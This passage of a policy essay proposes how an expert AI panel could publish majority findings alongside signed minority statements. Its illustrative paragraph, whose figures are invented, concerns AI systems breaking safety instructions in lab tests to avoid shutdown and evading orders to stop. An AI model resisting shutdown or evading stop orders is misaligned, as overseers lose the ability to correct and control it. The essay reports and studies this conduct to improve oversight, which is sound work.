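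A majority text with minority statements therefore looks best for the Panel's contested findings. The main danger is that a majority that can outvote the minority may make stronger claims than the evidence justifies and leave the minority to object in its statement. The Panel should first agree on as much as it can and vote only on what remains.

The panel also needs rules for dissenting statements. Each should address a particular finding, cite evidence, and name something that would change its signatories' minds. A single member should be able to submit one, because requiring more signatures would silence a lone expert who happened to be right, and readers can see when a statement has only one signature.

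Signing could be risky for some members. An employee of an AI company may not want to sign a claim that the industry's safeguards don't work, and a member from an authoritarian country may fear government reprisals. The Panel could count everyone's view in a private ballot and leave signatures voluntary. A statement might then have twelve supporters but only seven signatures, which is still far more informative than a disclaimer.

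### A model paragraph

The Panel already reports that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Its members may well disagree about what that means for ordinary use. The paragraph below shows how they could report such a disagreement. The numbers and the members' reasons are invented.

*All forty members agree that some AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. They disagree about whether these tests are a good guide to ordinary use. Twenty-three members think they are, because developers train agents to finish tasks, and a shutdown prevents that in either setting. Twelve think they are not, because the testers gave the agents conflicting instructions that users rarely give. Five think the evidence supports neither view. Independent evaluators could help to settle this by searching a year of company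 records for clear orders to stop. If agents evaded fewer than one order in 100,000, the twenty-three would be much less concerned. If they evaded more than one in 1,000, the twelve would accept that the tests were a good guide. A rate in between would change few minds. Only the companies hold these records. Statements from both groups follow.*

The paragraph opens with what everyone accepts, so nobody can cite the disagreement as proof that the tests themselves are in doubt. Each group gives a reason specific enough for an outsider to challenge. For example, a researcher who doubts the twelve could repeat the tests without the conflicting instructions. By the end, a minister knows what to request from the companies.

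The two thresholds are the most useful part, and probably the hardest to agree on. Without them, each group could claim afterwards that the records supported its view, much as both sides did after the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. If some members cannot name any result that would change their minds, the Panel should print that too.
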